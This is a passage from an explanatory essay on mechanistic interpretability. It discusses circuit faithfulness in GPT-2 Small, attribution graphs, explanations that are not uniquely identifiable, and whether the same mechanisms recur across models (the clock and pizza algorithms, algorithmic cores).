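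Wang and colleagues specified their circuit by its edges but tested it by ablating nodes. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated edges at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score rose well above 100 per cent, meaning that the isolated circuit favoured the correct name more strongly than the whole model did. This test matches the original hypothesis best, so the result counts against the circuit. The score was lower when they used single corrupted prompts instead of averages, and also when they ablated at every token position.

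A circuit's score depends even on how it is averaged across prompts. Suppose that the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100 per cent if we compare the averages. If we instead calculate a percentage for each prompt first, we get 75 and 200, which average 137.5. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues found that the second gave substantially higher scores for the IOI circuit.

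This example also shows that errors on different prompts can cancel. Scores for single prompts varied widely, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. So the IOI circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences, which is a serious weakness if the circuit is meant to explain how the model handles each one.

The choice of replacement value partly determines what the circuit has to explain. Miller and colleagues demonstrate this on a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries only the positions of the characters. Positions are the same in every input, so replacing the edge's value with one from another input changes nothing, and the edge seems unnecessary. Replacing the value with zeros removes the position information, and the edge becomes essential.

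Conmy and colleagues had counted this edge as part of the correct circuit, but their search replaced activations with values from other inputs, and ACDC had scored badly. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the correct circuit and to search for it, ACDC and both rival methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

The IOI circuit depends on a similar choice. Wang and colleagues replaced activations with their averages over sentences that contain three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name occurs twice, but keeps what those sentences have in common, including the fact that a name should come next. The circuit therefore explains why the model outputs "Mary" rather than "John", but not why it outputs a name at all. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation for anyone who wants the circuit to explain that too.

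I would not conclude that circuit scores are meaningless.

A score is informative when the ablation removes exactly the information the explanation is about and the researcher reports how much the score varies between prompts.

### New sentences and shared heads

The set of prompts limits what a circuit explains as much as the ablation does. Wang and colleagues built their sentences from 15 templates, each in two versions, with the repeated name either first or second in the opening clause. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit was consistently more faithful on one version than on the other.

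A larger change of format tests whether the circuit predicts anything new. If the model finds the answer by excluding the repeated name, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues tested passages that name both people, add a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and end with John giving something away. The model preferred the wrong name 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the middle sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors.

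The prediction succeeded, but the same result shows that the explanation is incomplete. Taken literally, the three-step procedure would eliminate both names and leave none to output, yet the model still preferred the right name in about three-quarters of cases. In these passages, the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the original sentences did not contain. Either the model has further mechanisms or the heads follow a more general rule than the procedure describes.

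The parts of a circuit can also serve other tasks. In GPT-2 Small, the previous-token head 4.11 and the induction head 5.5 work together to continue repeated patterns. Both are also in the IOI circuit, where other heads use the induction head's output as a pointer to the first "John". Head 10.7 acts as a negative name mover in the same circuit, which is one case of the copy suppression it performs more generally.

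Reuse makes circuits more useful, because what researchers learn about a head in one task gives them a hypothesis about the next. But they cannot simply carry over the head's label. The induction head attends in the same way in both tasks, but its contribution depends on which later heads use its output. The circuit includes this information, which a description of the head alone would lack.

### Attribution graphs

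The IOI circuit consists of whole heads, which often have several functions. Attribution graphs instead use learned features as nodes, and each describes how the model produced one output on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds these graphs in two stages.

The researchers first replace the model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder trained to imitate them. The resulting replacement model keeps the original attention layers but is only a rough copy of the original model. They tested the largest version for an 18-layer model on prompts that the original answered correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. The two models agreed on the most likely next token half of the time.

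For each prompt, they then make a local replacement model. They add back whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret, and fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values they had in the original model. The outputs now match exactly. Because the remaining steps between features are linear, the input to a feature $t$ is a simple sum over earlier nodes:

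$$h_t=\sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of node $s$, and $w_{s\to t}$ is the sum over all the linear paths from $s$ to $t$. Each term $a_sw_{s\to t}$ is an edge of the graph. Even a short prompt's graph can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune it. Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour that the graph explains by about a fifth. The researchers then group similar features by hand into "supernodes".

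Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by Anthropic. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". It could reach this answer through a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, or by first identifying the state as Texas. The graph contained both routes. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with features for saying a capital to promote "Austin", and "Dallas" features also promoted "Austin" directly.

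The team checked this account by changing features in the original model:

- Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected those for saying a capital. The model then named other state capitals.
- Suppressing the features for saying a capital made the model give answers that were not capitals.
- Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features, taken from a prompt about Oakland, made the model answer "Sacramento".

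The last experiment is the most convincing because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not produce "Sacramento". It also shows that features from one prompt can have the same function in another.

Other checks gave less clear results. Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the ones place. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The experiment supports the division into pathways but not a precise account of how each one works.

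These interventions are also only partly independent evidence. The team's method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so results for features before that layer are guaranteed to match the graph's direct effects. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's actual output.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts tried, and that the published cases come from these successes. Even in those cases, the graphs capture only a small part of the mechanism. They don't explain why the model attends where it does, because the method holds attention patterns fixed. An attribution graph of the IOI circuit would therefore omit the central step, in which the S-inhibition heads redirect the name movers' attention.

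Other researchers have since taken up the method. Anthropic released an open-source library for finding circuits, and Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations. *ADAG* (2026) automates the grouping and labelling of features, which Lindsey and colleagues did by hand. It tests this on questions about state capitals because researchers had found very similar two-step circuits in Llama 3.1 8B.

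### Does an attribution graph explain the computation?

Bushnaq and colleagues object that explaining an attribution graph is not the same as explaining the network's computation. A full explanation should be an algorithm that computes the network's output from its input. Nobody can calculate a model's output from an attribution graph without running the model. The graph records how strongly one node influenced another on a given prompt, but not the function that connects them, so it cannot be used to predict what would have happened if the first node had been twice as active.

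Bushnaq and colleagues make this objection to graphs in general, including their own, which connect pieces of the model's weights. They add that calculating an influence from gradients can underestimate it. If an attention head already puts nearly all its weight on one token, a slight change to its input has almost no effect, although removing that input altogether might have a large one.

They also criticize replacement models. A transcoder is much wider than the layer it replaces and uses different nonlinear units, so it can perform computations that the original layer could not. It may therefore reach the same outputs by another route.

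Ameisen and colleagues had already conceded much of this. They state that the local replacement model may use different mechanisms even though its outputs match the original model's exactly, and compare it to an approximation of a curve that is accurate only near one point. They therefore treat attribution graphs as hypotheses and test them by intervening in the original model. Bushnaq and colleagues also consider the graphs useful as a basic picture of how information flows.

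Interventions answer the criticism of replacement models better than they answer the main objection. If replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features changes the answer to "Sacramento", the original model must use something like those features. But the experiment does not supply the missing functions between the nodes. The IOI circuit does better here because researchers can run it. With everything else held at average values, its heads still compute an answer from the sentence. However, researchers are still running a set of trained heads, and the three-step description of those heads does not reproduce the model's behaviour when both names occur twice.

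Ameisen and colleagues also tried to get beyond single prompts by calculating fixed weights between features from the replacement model. Many of the largest weights connected features that are never active together, so they had no effect in practice. Weighting each connection by how often its two features are active together made the results easier to interpret. But it also made some connections prominent even though their underlying weights were extremely small, so the researchers do not consider the problem solved.

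### Benchmarks for finding and explaining circuits

Benchmarks now test finding a circuit separately from explaining what its parts do. MIB (Mueller and colleagues, 2025) tests the first, scoring methods on two metrics derived from faithfulness, according to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026). A shared benchmark makes methods comparable, but a metric based on faithfulness needs a rule for ablating the rest of the model. A high score therefore shows that a method finds good circuits under that rule.

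Another approach is to build models whose circuits are known in advance. InterpBench starts with transformers compiled from short programs and retrains them so that their weights resemble those of ordinary models while the circuit stays the same. Khan and colleagues used 84 of these models to test the second skill, giving language-model agents a circuit that was already located and asking them to explain its 163 components. The agents examined each component, proposed a role for it and tested the proposal by experiment.

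The best agent at sorting components into five general roles got 79 per cent right, and the best at describing each circuit's overall task got 83 per cent right. Detailed descriptions of single components were worse, with a top score of 0.59 out of 1. The stronger agents usually proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations, but often failed to test them properly. GPT-5.4, for example, succeeded in only 52 per cent of its attempts to run code.

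These circuits have about two components on average. A more realistic case is a published circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight of ten components correctly, and GPT-5.4 explained six correctly and three partly.

Circuits from ordinary models make awkward tests because the agents may have read about them. Khan and colleagues excluded InterpBench's two IOI tasks for this reason. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 described the IOI circuit as published work and listed individual heads by number. The answer wrongly credited the discovery to Anthropic and described the S-inhibition heads as lowering the logit of the repeated name, when they mainly affect where the name movers attend.

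## What follows if one behaviour has several circuits?

More than one circuit for a behaviour may pass the same tests. An explanation is non-identifiable if several incompatible explanations fit the same evidence equally well. The term comes from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely.

### One small network, several explanations

The exclusive-or function (XOR) has two inputs, $A$ and $B$, and is true when exactly one of them is true. The following network computes it with four hidden neurons, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero:

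$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(A+B),\quad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(A+B-1),\quad h_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(A-B),\quad h_4=\mathrm{ReLU}(B-A)$$

$$y=(h_1-2h_2)+(h_3+h_4)$$

The network answers "true" when $y$ is above 0.5.

| $A$ | $B$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | $h_4$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neurons $h_1$ and $h_2$ work with the sum of the inputs, and $h_3$ and $h_4$ work with their difference. If we delete either pair, the other still gives 1 for "true" and 0 for "false", so the sum route and the difference route are both perfectly faithful circuits. Of the 15 ways to keep at least one hidden neuron, six, including these two, give the right answer on all four inputs.

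The sum route also has more than one description. If any value above zero counts as true, $h_1$ computes "A or B" and $h_2$ computes "A and B". The output rule could then be "$h_1$ and not $h_2$" or "exactly one of $h_1$ and $h_2$". These rules give different outputs only when $h_1$ is false and $h_2$ is true, which no input produces. We can intervene to test which rule is correct by deleting the difference route and setting $h_1$ to 0 and $h_2$ to 1. The output is −2, which counts as false, so the correct rule is "$h_1$ and not $h_2$".

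### Exhaustive search in small networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. The network was small enough to search exhaustively for explanations, and they compared two strategies.

The circuit-first strategy finds a part of the network that does the task and then interprets it. The team ran every possible subnetwork by itself and kept the 85 circuits that made no errors. For each circuit, they then tried to assign a logic gate to each neuron, layer by layer, so that the gate's value always agreed with the neuron's activation. They found an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit.

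The algorithm-first strategy starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for neurons that carry out its steps. Suppose that the neurons $V$ are meant to hold the algorithm's variable $v$. The researcher runs the network on a source input $s$, records $V$, and inserts that value into a run on a base input $b$. The researcher then makes the same exchange in the algorithm and compares the two outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs on which they agree:

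$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{|D|^2}\sum_{b,s\in D}\mathbf{1}\big[N_{V\leftarrow V(s)}(b)=\mathcal{A}_{v\leftarrow v(s)}(b)\big]$$

Méloux and colleagues tested only two algorithms and found 159 ways to place one or the other in the network that scored perfectly on a causal test. Both algorithms had perfect placements, so the test could not determine which one the network used.

These totals include some explanations that barely differ. In another XOR network, the team listed all 24 interpretations of one circuit. Half label the first neuron "not both" and half label it "neither", because the two halves set the boundary between true and false at different activation values. Some pairs differ only in the last gate, and only for a combination of values that the earlier neurons never produce.

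As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first strategy. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. The same effect might reduce the number in language models, which do many tasks with the same weights, but Méloux and colleagues did not test transformers.

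### Nearly separate circuits in GPT-2 Small

Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, but researchers can search for alternatives to a circuit they already have. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this mainly in GPT-2 Small in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They looked for what they call sheaves, which are circuits that can do a task when all edges outside the circuit carry zero.

Their search gives each edge $e$ a learnable number $l_e$, and $\sigma(l_e)$, which lies between 0 and 1, expresses how strongly the search favours keeping that edge. Training favours circuits that do the task with few edges and leave a remainder that cannot do it. Once the search has found a circuit $R$, the next search adds a penalty for using the same edges:

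$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}}(R)=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in R}\sigma(l_e)$$

where $E$ is the set of all edges. For each task, the table compares two circuits found in this way. Overlap is the number of edges or nodes in both circuits divided by the number in at least one.

| Task | Accuracy | Edge overlap | Node overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | 100% and 100% | 4.1% | 64.2% |
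| Six grammatical agreement tasks, such as "herself" after "Margaret is describing" | 91.3% to 100% | 5.3% to 7.5% | 49.0% to 71.8% |
| Naming the next variable in Python documentation | 98.9% and 100% | 11.0% | 93.0% |

The two IOI circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share 96. Two random sets of these sizes, drawn from the model's roughly 32,500 edges, would share about 46. The circuits use many of the same heads and MLP layers but connect them differently. Two searches without the overlap penalty produced IOI circuits with an edge overlap of 18.5 per cent, so the penalty accounts for much of the separation, but most edges differed even without it.

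Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the same task are active during normal operation, unlike backup heads, which take over only after an ablation. Their experiments show only that different subgraphs can do the task in isolation. When they removed the first IOI circuit from the model, accuracy fell to about 46 per cent, although 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remained. In the XOR network, by contrast, removing one route leaves the other working.

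The IOI circuits also have more in common than their low overlap suggests. Twenty searches with the penalty produced circuits that shared only 11 edges, but those 11 did the task with over 90 per cent accuracy. Three edges alone reached 86.7 per cent. They run from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to the value input of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. Removing these three edges from the circuits lowered their average accuracy to 52.3 per cent, close to chance.

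Head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, normally works against the right answer on this task, but in the three-edge circuit it must favour it. Its queries and keys receive no information from the text, so it spreads its attention evenly over the sentence. The wrong name occurs twice, so the head probably lowers its logit more than the correct name's, leaving the correct name ahead. If so, the circuit solves the task by a shortcut that depends on switching off the rest of the model.

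Chen and colleagues argue that even these three edges are not essential. When they divided the sentences by the order of the names and searched each group separately, they found accurate circuits without any of the three. But within each group, the correct name always has the same position in the opening clause, so a circuit could succeed by using position alone, without detecting which name occurs twice. On the undivided task, no search that excluded the three edges found a circuit with more than 80 per cent accuracy.

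The low overlap also depends on how much of the model's output a circuit has to reproduce. Using a different search method, Chen and colleagues compared circuits found with a goal based only on the task and circuits that had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. For IOI, the lowest overlap between circuits was 6.4 per cent under the task goal and 34 per cent under the full-vocabulary goal. Many of the alternative circuits may therefore exist only because a circuit can pass the test while reproducing so little of the model's output.

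Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect alternative circuits. If each edge adds a roughly fixed amount to each output, a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' effects. Rounding each of $D$ outputs to one of $b$ values leaves at most $b^D$ different results. When there are more circuits than results, at least two circuits must have nearly the same effect.

This guarantee holds only for tests with few outputs. By the theorem's count, GPT-2 Small has 156 removable parts, which give fewer than $10^{46}$ circuits of any one size. If each output can take 100 values, 23 outputs allow $10^{46}$ results, so no two circuits of the same size have to give the same result. The counting argument also shows only that two circuits match each other, and the theorem assumes that they match the full model.

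### Redundant routes or several descriptions?

A count of passing circuits does not show whether a network contains several processes or one process with several descriptions. The XOR network has examples of both. It contains two routes, both active whenever the answer is "true", but the two rules for the output of the sum route are competing descriptions of one process.

Language models also contain redundant routes. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that models use different kinds of mechanism in parallel, with general procedures alongside memorised fragments and simple heuristics. For example, both MLP layers and attention heads recall facts. The two routes from "Dallas" to "Austin" in Claude 3.5 Haiku are another example. These claims are about what the model contains, so they would remain true even if researchers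 had a perfect method for finding circuits.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that circuits can also differ when the computation is the same. They used a copying task, a form of induction in which the repeated pattern is several tokens long, and varied how common the tokens were in the training data. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In the largest model, circuits for different frequency groups had an average edge overlap of 37 per cent. Circuits from repeated searches within one group overlapped almost as little, at 38 per cent, so most of the variation had little to do with frequency.

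The team then tested whether the differences mattered. They started with the edges shared by all conditions and added those found for only one frequency group. The resulting gain in accuracy on the other groups was 81 to 97 per cent of the gain on that group. They also inserted internal activations from one frequency group into runs on another. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted activations at least 94 per cent of the time.

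To check that the method could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue signalled that the model should copy an answer from the prompt, and another that it should ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. Ablation confirmed that six of the models used different parts for the two rules. In these models, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79 per cent and circuits for different rules by 21 per cent. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

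The copying experiments show that finding different circuits doesn't establish that the model uses different mechanisms. They don't rule out several routes, because a search might choose different edges precisely when several routes would work. Bayat Makou and colleagues say that most of their results are equally compatible with real redundancy. To establish redundancy, researchers would have to ablate several of the circuits in a targeted way and test what the model can still do without each.

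### Does it follow that no circuit is the explanation?

If several circuits pass the test, one of them may still be the explanation, or they may explain the behaviour together. In the XOR network, the sum route and the difference route are each incomplete explanations, but together, with the formula that adds them, they explain the network completely. When the circuits are alternative descriptions of one process, several may pass only because the test was too weak to exclude the wrong ones.

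If a task has several circuits, a researcher who has found one faithful circuit cannot call it "the circuit" for that task. Chen and colleagues say that discovered circuits remain meaningful and causally relevant, although each is only one of many.

The obvious remedy is a stricter test, such as setting $h_1$ to 0 and $h_2$ to 1, which excluded a rule that fitted all four inputs. Méloux and colleagues suggest making fuller use of causal abstraction, a formal relation under which a simple causal model correctly summarises a more detailed one. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) defines it through a map from the network's states to the algorithm's states, which must also translate interventions on one into interventions on the other. Méloux and colleagues point out that their interchange test does not fully implement causal abstraction, which must account for every state of the network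 and justify whatever it omits. However, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that partly correct explanations are hard to assess this way, because an algorithm either is or is not a causal abstraction of a network, and most explanations of language models are only partly correct.

Preferring the shortest explanation is less promising. The sum route and the difference route each have two neurons, so length does not distinguish them. Méloux and colleagues also found that sparsity did not single out one explanation in their networks, and they see no good reason to reject a different account for needing one more node. The three-edge IOI circuit is by far the shortest candidate, yet it probably misdescribes how the model does the task. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires an explanation to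 give a continuous causal chain from cause to effect. The three edges form such a chain only in a model whose other edges carry zero.

Another option is to keep only what the alternative circuits have in common. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds a circuit for each input and defines the task's circuit as the components that appear in at least a chosen share of these circuits. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' experiments, the choice of share greatly affected accuracy. Edges common to all five conditions retained only 14 per cent of the full circuit's accuracy in the largest model, while edges common to at least three recovered almost all of it in every model above 70 million parameters.

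Keeping only the parts that the circuits share removes accidental differences between searches, but it fails when the redundancy is real. The two routes in the XOR network have no hidden neurons in common, so nothing would remain. In that case it is better to treat the redundancy as a fact about the model and explain how the routes combine. Biologists do the same with degeneracy, where different structures in an organism perform the same function.

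Some alternative explanations might pass every possible test. Méloux and colleagues compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which make the same predictions but describe the world in different terms. If two explanations of a model were equivalent in this way, researchers could use either for prediction and control, but neither would be the only correct one. Nothing found in language models so far requires this conclusion, because researchers have not yet tried all the interventions that might distinguish the candidates.

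### Multiple realisability

In the philosophy of mind, a state is multiply realisable if different physical systems can produce it. Hilary Putnam argued in the 1960s that pain is such a state, since humans and octopuses might both feel pain despite having very different nervous systems. If so, pain is not identical to any one type of brain state, and psychologists can describe what pain does without describing neurons.

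The analogy with Putnam's multiple realisability holds for redundant routes, such as the sum and difference routes, which both compute XOR. A description of the function is true of both routes, but a description of particular neurons is true of only one. Putnam's cases involve different creatures, though, so separately trained models that perform the same task are a closer parallel than two routes in one model. The analogy fails for competing descriptions of the sum route, because there is only one process to describe.

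The details of a mechanism still matter when a behaviour is multiply realisable. The two XOR routes agree on the four inputs in the table, but not on all others. If $A$ and $B$ are both 0.5, the sum route gives 1 and the difference route gives 0. The whole network gives 1 and answers "true", but someone who had found only the difference route would have predicted "false".

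## Do the same mechanisms recur in different models?

The universality hypothesis holds that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. Any explanation of a whole family of models depends on it. For example, Wang and colleagues identified 26 attention heads that GPT-2 Small uses to choose between two names. This finding supports a claim about transformers in general only if other transformers do the task the same way.

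Heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, since swapping two of them leaves the model's output unchanged, so researchers cannot test whether a mechanism recurs by looking at the same head number in two models. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) applied one procedure for finding copying heads to GPT-2 Small and to DistilGPT2, a six-layer model, and found candidates at different positions. The paper treats this as a check on the procedure, not as evidence about a shared circuit.

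A useful comparison between models has to be more abstract. Researchers can compare the roles that parts play, the algorithms the models follow or the information their activations carry. Two models may match on one of these and differ on another.

### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition is the best-studied example. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add two numbers $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 58 and give the remainder after dividing by 59. The networks they analysed most closely represent each number as a point on a circle:

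$$E_a=(\cos wa,\ \sin wa),\qquad w=\frac{2\pi k}{59}$$

The whole number $k$ sets the order of the numbers around a circle, and a network usually has several circles with different values of $k$.

Some networks appear to add the two angles, the way we work out that three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. Zhong and colleagues call this the clock algorithm. It requires multiplying sines and cosines, because $\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\cos wb-\sin wa\sin wb$, and attention can compute these products.

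Other networks take the midpoint between the two points. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by working out which narrow slice of the circle contains the midpoint. This is the pizza algorithm, and it needs only absolute values, which an MLP can easily compute. The two algorithms give a candidate answer $c$ these logits:

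$$Q_{\text{clock}}=\cos w(a+b-c),\qquad Q_{\text{pizza}}=\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c)$$

Both formulas give their highest value for the right answer, but the extra factor in the pizza formula shrinks as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour dial, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the midpoint can't be used to tell their sums, 8 and 10, apart. A pizza network therefore needs several circles, so that numbers far apart on one are closer together on another.

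Zhong and colleagues compared a transformer with ordinary attention to one whose attention weights were all fixed at the same value. They measured "distance irrelevance", which is near 0 if the difference between $a$ and $b$ determines the logit of the right answer and near 1 if the difference has no influence. It was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention, as expected for the pizza algorithm, and 0.85 for the ordinary one. When they kept only one circle, the fixed-attention network's accuracy fell to zero at certain differences, while the ordinary network's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

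They then trained networks with mixtures of the two kinds of attention. Networks with little ordinary attention usually learned the pizza algorithm and those with more learned the clock algorithm, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed more ordinary attention to learn the clock algorithm. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that mastered the task arranged the numbers in circles, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how the others did it.

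### One algorithm underneath both

These results looked like a counterexample to universality, since small changes of design produced different algorithms for the same task. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clock and pizza networks are two versions of one procedure. In both, neurons in the first layer after attention receive approximately

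$$N(a,b)=\cos\left(\frac{2\pi fa}{n}+\phi_L\right)+\cos\left(\frac{2\pi fb}{n}+\phi_R\right)$$

where $n$ is the number we divide by, $f$ is the neuron's frequency, and $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ are shifts that training sets.

The procedure resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. A neuron in these networks corresponds to a looser condition, because it is active when the answer belongs to a certain group of numbers, which are neighbours on a circle ordered by the neuron's frequency. Neurons with other frequencies respond to other groups, and the right answer is the number that fits them all best. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed for the right answer to stand out clearly grows only with the logarithm of $n$, and the networks they trained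 followed this pattern.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the clock algorithm doesn't arise in practice. They examined all the neurons of one frequency together in the clock and pizza networks published by Zhong and colleagues. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation, and the inputs formed the same disc, the shape produced by adding two points on a circle. They also proved that, under their assumptions, such a group of neurons must encode either this disc or a torus, the surface of a ring. The disc appears if the two shifts in each neuron are equal. Across 703 trained networks, those with ordinary and fixed attention were almost indistinguishable by this measure.

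Networks that received the two numbers' vectors side by side, rather than added together, learned the torus instead. Since the disc is a linear projection of the torus, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that a modified form of universality holds, in which networks learn either one shared shape or a projection of it.

That is a weaker claim than the original hypothesis, because a projection loses information. For example, the pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) meet at the centre of the disc but are separate points on the torus. We can treat the two as one mechanism when explaining how networks combine frequencies, but not when predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong.

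A shared disc in the first layer also does not explain why the logits differ. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) measured distance irrelevance in networks trained with several learning rules and found values between 0.976 and 0.990, far from the pizza network's 0.17. The same paper cautions against identifying a mechanism by how well a formula fits, because clock formulas explained 81 per cent of the variance in artificial pizza data, and pizza formulas explained the same share in artificial clock data.

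Conflicting explanations from researchers can also be mistaken for differences between networks. McCracken and colleagues report that one team concluded that networks trained to combine permutations use an extended version of the clock. A second team trained networks under identical conditions and gave a quite different explanation. Some apparent failures of universality may therefore be cases of non-identifiability.

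### Algorithmic cores

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, proposes comparing models by what stays the same when their weights differ. An algorithmic core is a small set of directions in a layer's activations that is both sufficient and necessary for a task. To find it, Schiffman records the activations in a matrix $H$, with one row per input and the mean subtracted. A second matrix $J$ records how much each task output would change if the activation moved slightly in each direction. The method then decomposes their product:

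$$HJ^{T}=U\Sigma V^{T}$$

A direction scores highly only if the activations vary along it and the output is sensitive to it. The core is the space spanned by the few highest-scoring directions. It is sufficient if the model still does the task when only the core remains, and necessary if removing it reduces performance to about chance.

Schiffman first trained three one-layer transformers with different random starting weights on four-state sequences. At each step, the sequence stayed in its current state with probability 0.75 or moved to the next with probability 0.25. The best possible accuracy is 75 per cent, and chance is 25 per cent. Each model had 64-dimensional activations and a three-dimensional core. Keeping only the core left accuracy at 74.8 per cent, and removing it lowered accuracy to between 23.7 and 26.1 per cent.

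The three cores lay in nearly unrelated directions, with an overlap between 0.02 and 0.04, where 1 would mean the same subspace. Yet they contained almost the same information. Canonical correlation analysis, which finds the best linear match between two sets of variables, gave correlations of 0.999 for the first two dimensions and 0.93 to 0.96 for the third. Schiffman puts the average near 0.99.

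The low overlap is not very surprising, because two random three-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space overlap by about 0.05 on average, and nothing in the architecture makes separately trained models learn the same directions. Most of the evidence from the high correlations comes from the third dimension, where random subspaces gave a correlation of only 0.16, compared with 0.89 and 0.65 for the first two.

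Schiffman also fitted a linear rule for how each core's state changes from one token to the next. The rule's eigenvalues, which don't depend on the choice of coordinates, closely matched those of the process that generated the data. This is better evidence of a shared computation than the correlations are, but a model could hardly solve the task any other way. Predicting the next state requires only the current one, and four states take up exactly three dimensions once we subtract their mean. The models are similar because the task has this structure, so the result is little evidence about the transformer architecture.

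Modular addition allows more freedom, and the models' solutions to it were less similar. Three two-layer transformers all learned to represent "add one" as a set of rotations, but the rotations and their number differed between models.

### A shared direction in six language models

Schiffman next looked for cores in six language models: three sizes of GPT-2, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Gemma 2 with 9 billion and Qwen2.5 with 32 billion. The task was to choose between singular and plural verbs. In every model, one direction in a late layer was enough. The score in this experiment is the probability that a plural prompt makes the model favour plural verbs more than a singular prompt does, so 0.5 is chance:

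| Intervention | Score in the six models |
|---|---|
| Keep only the core direction | At least 0.91 |
| Remove the core direction | At most 0.25 |
| Reverse the activation along it | At most 0.10 |

For example, after "The key next to the cabinets", reversing the direction lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. The reversal also caused agreement errors throughout longer generated texts, including with verbs Schiffman had not used to find the direction.

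Schiffman gave the models the same prompts and measured where each prompt fell along each model's direction. The positions correlated at 0.92 to 0.97 between the GPT-2 models and at 0.62 to 0.94 between models of different families. Some correlation is inevitable because every direction separates singular from plural prompts. However, the correlations stayed positive after Schiffman removed the effects of the subject's and the distracting noun's number, so the similarity extends to finer differences between prompts.

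The shared direction shows that all six models represent grammatical number in a simple form and use it to choose a verb. It does not show which parts of each model compute the number or how, so two models could share the direction but compute the number with entirely different circuits.

The results for indirect object identification (IOI) come closer to a mechanism because they include some organisation. A core at the last token alone was sufficient but not necessary. Schiffman therefore extracted two cores, one at the repeated name and one at the last token, with 16 to 143 dimensions in total. Keeping only these two cores preserved the behaviour in all six models. Reversing either core made the model choose the wrong name, and removing both reduced performance towards chance.

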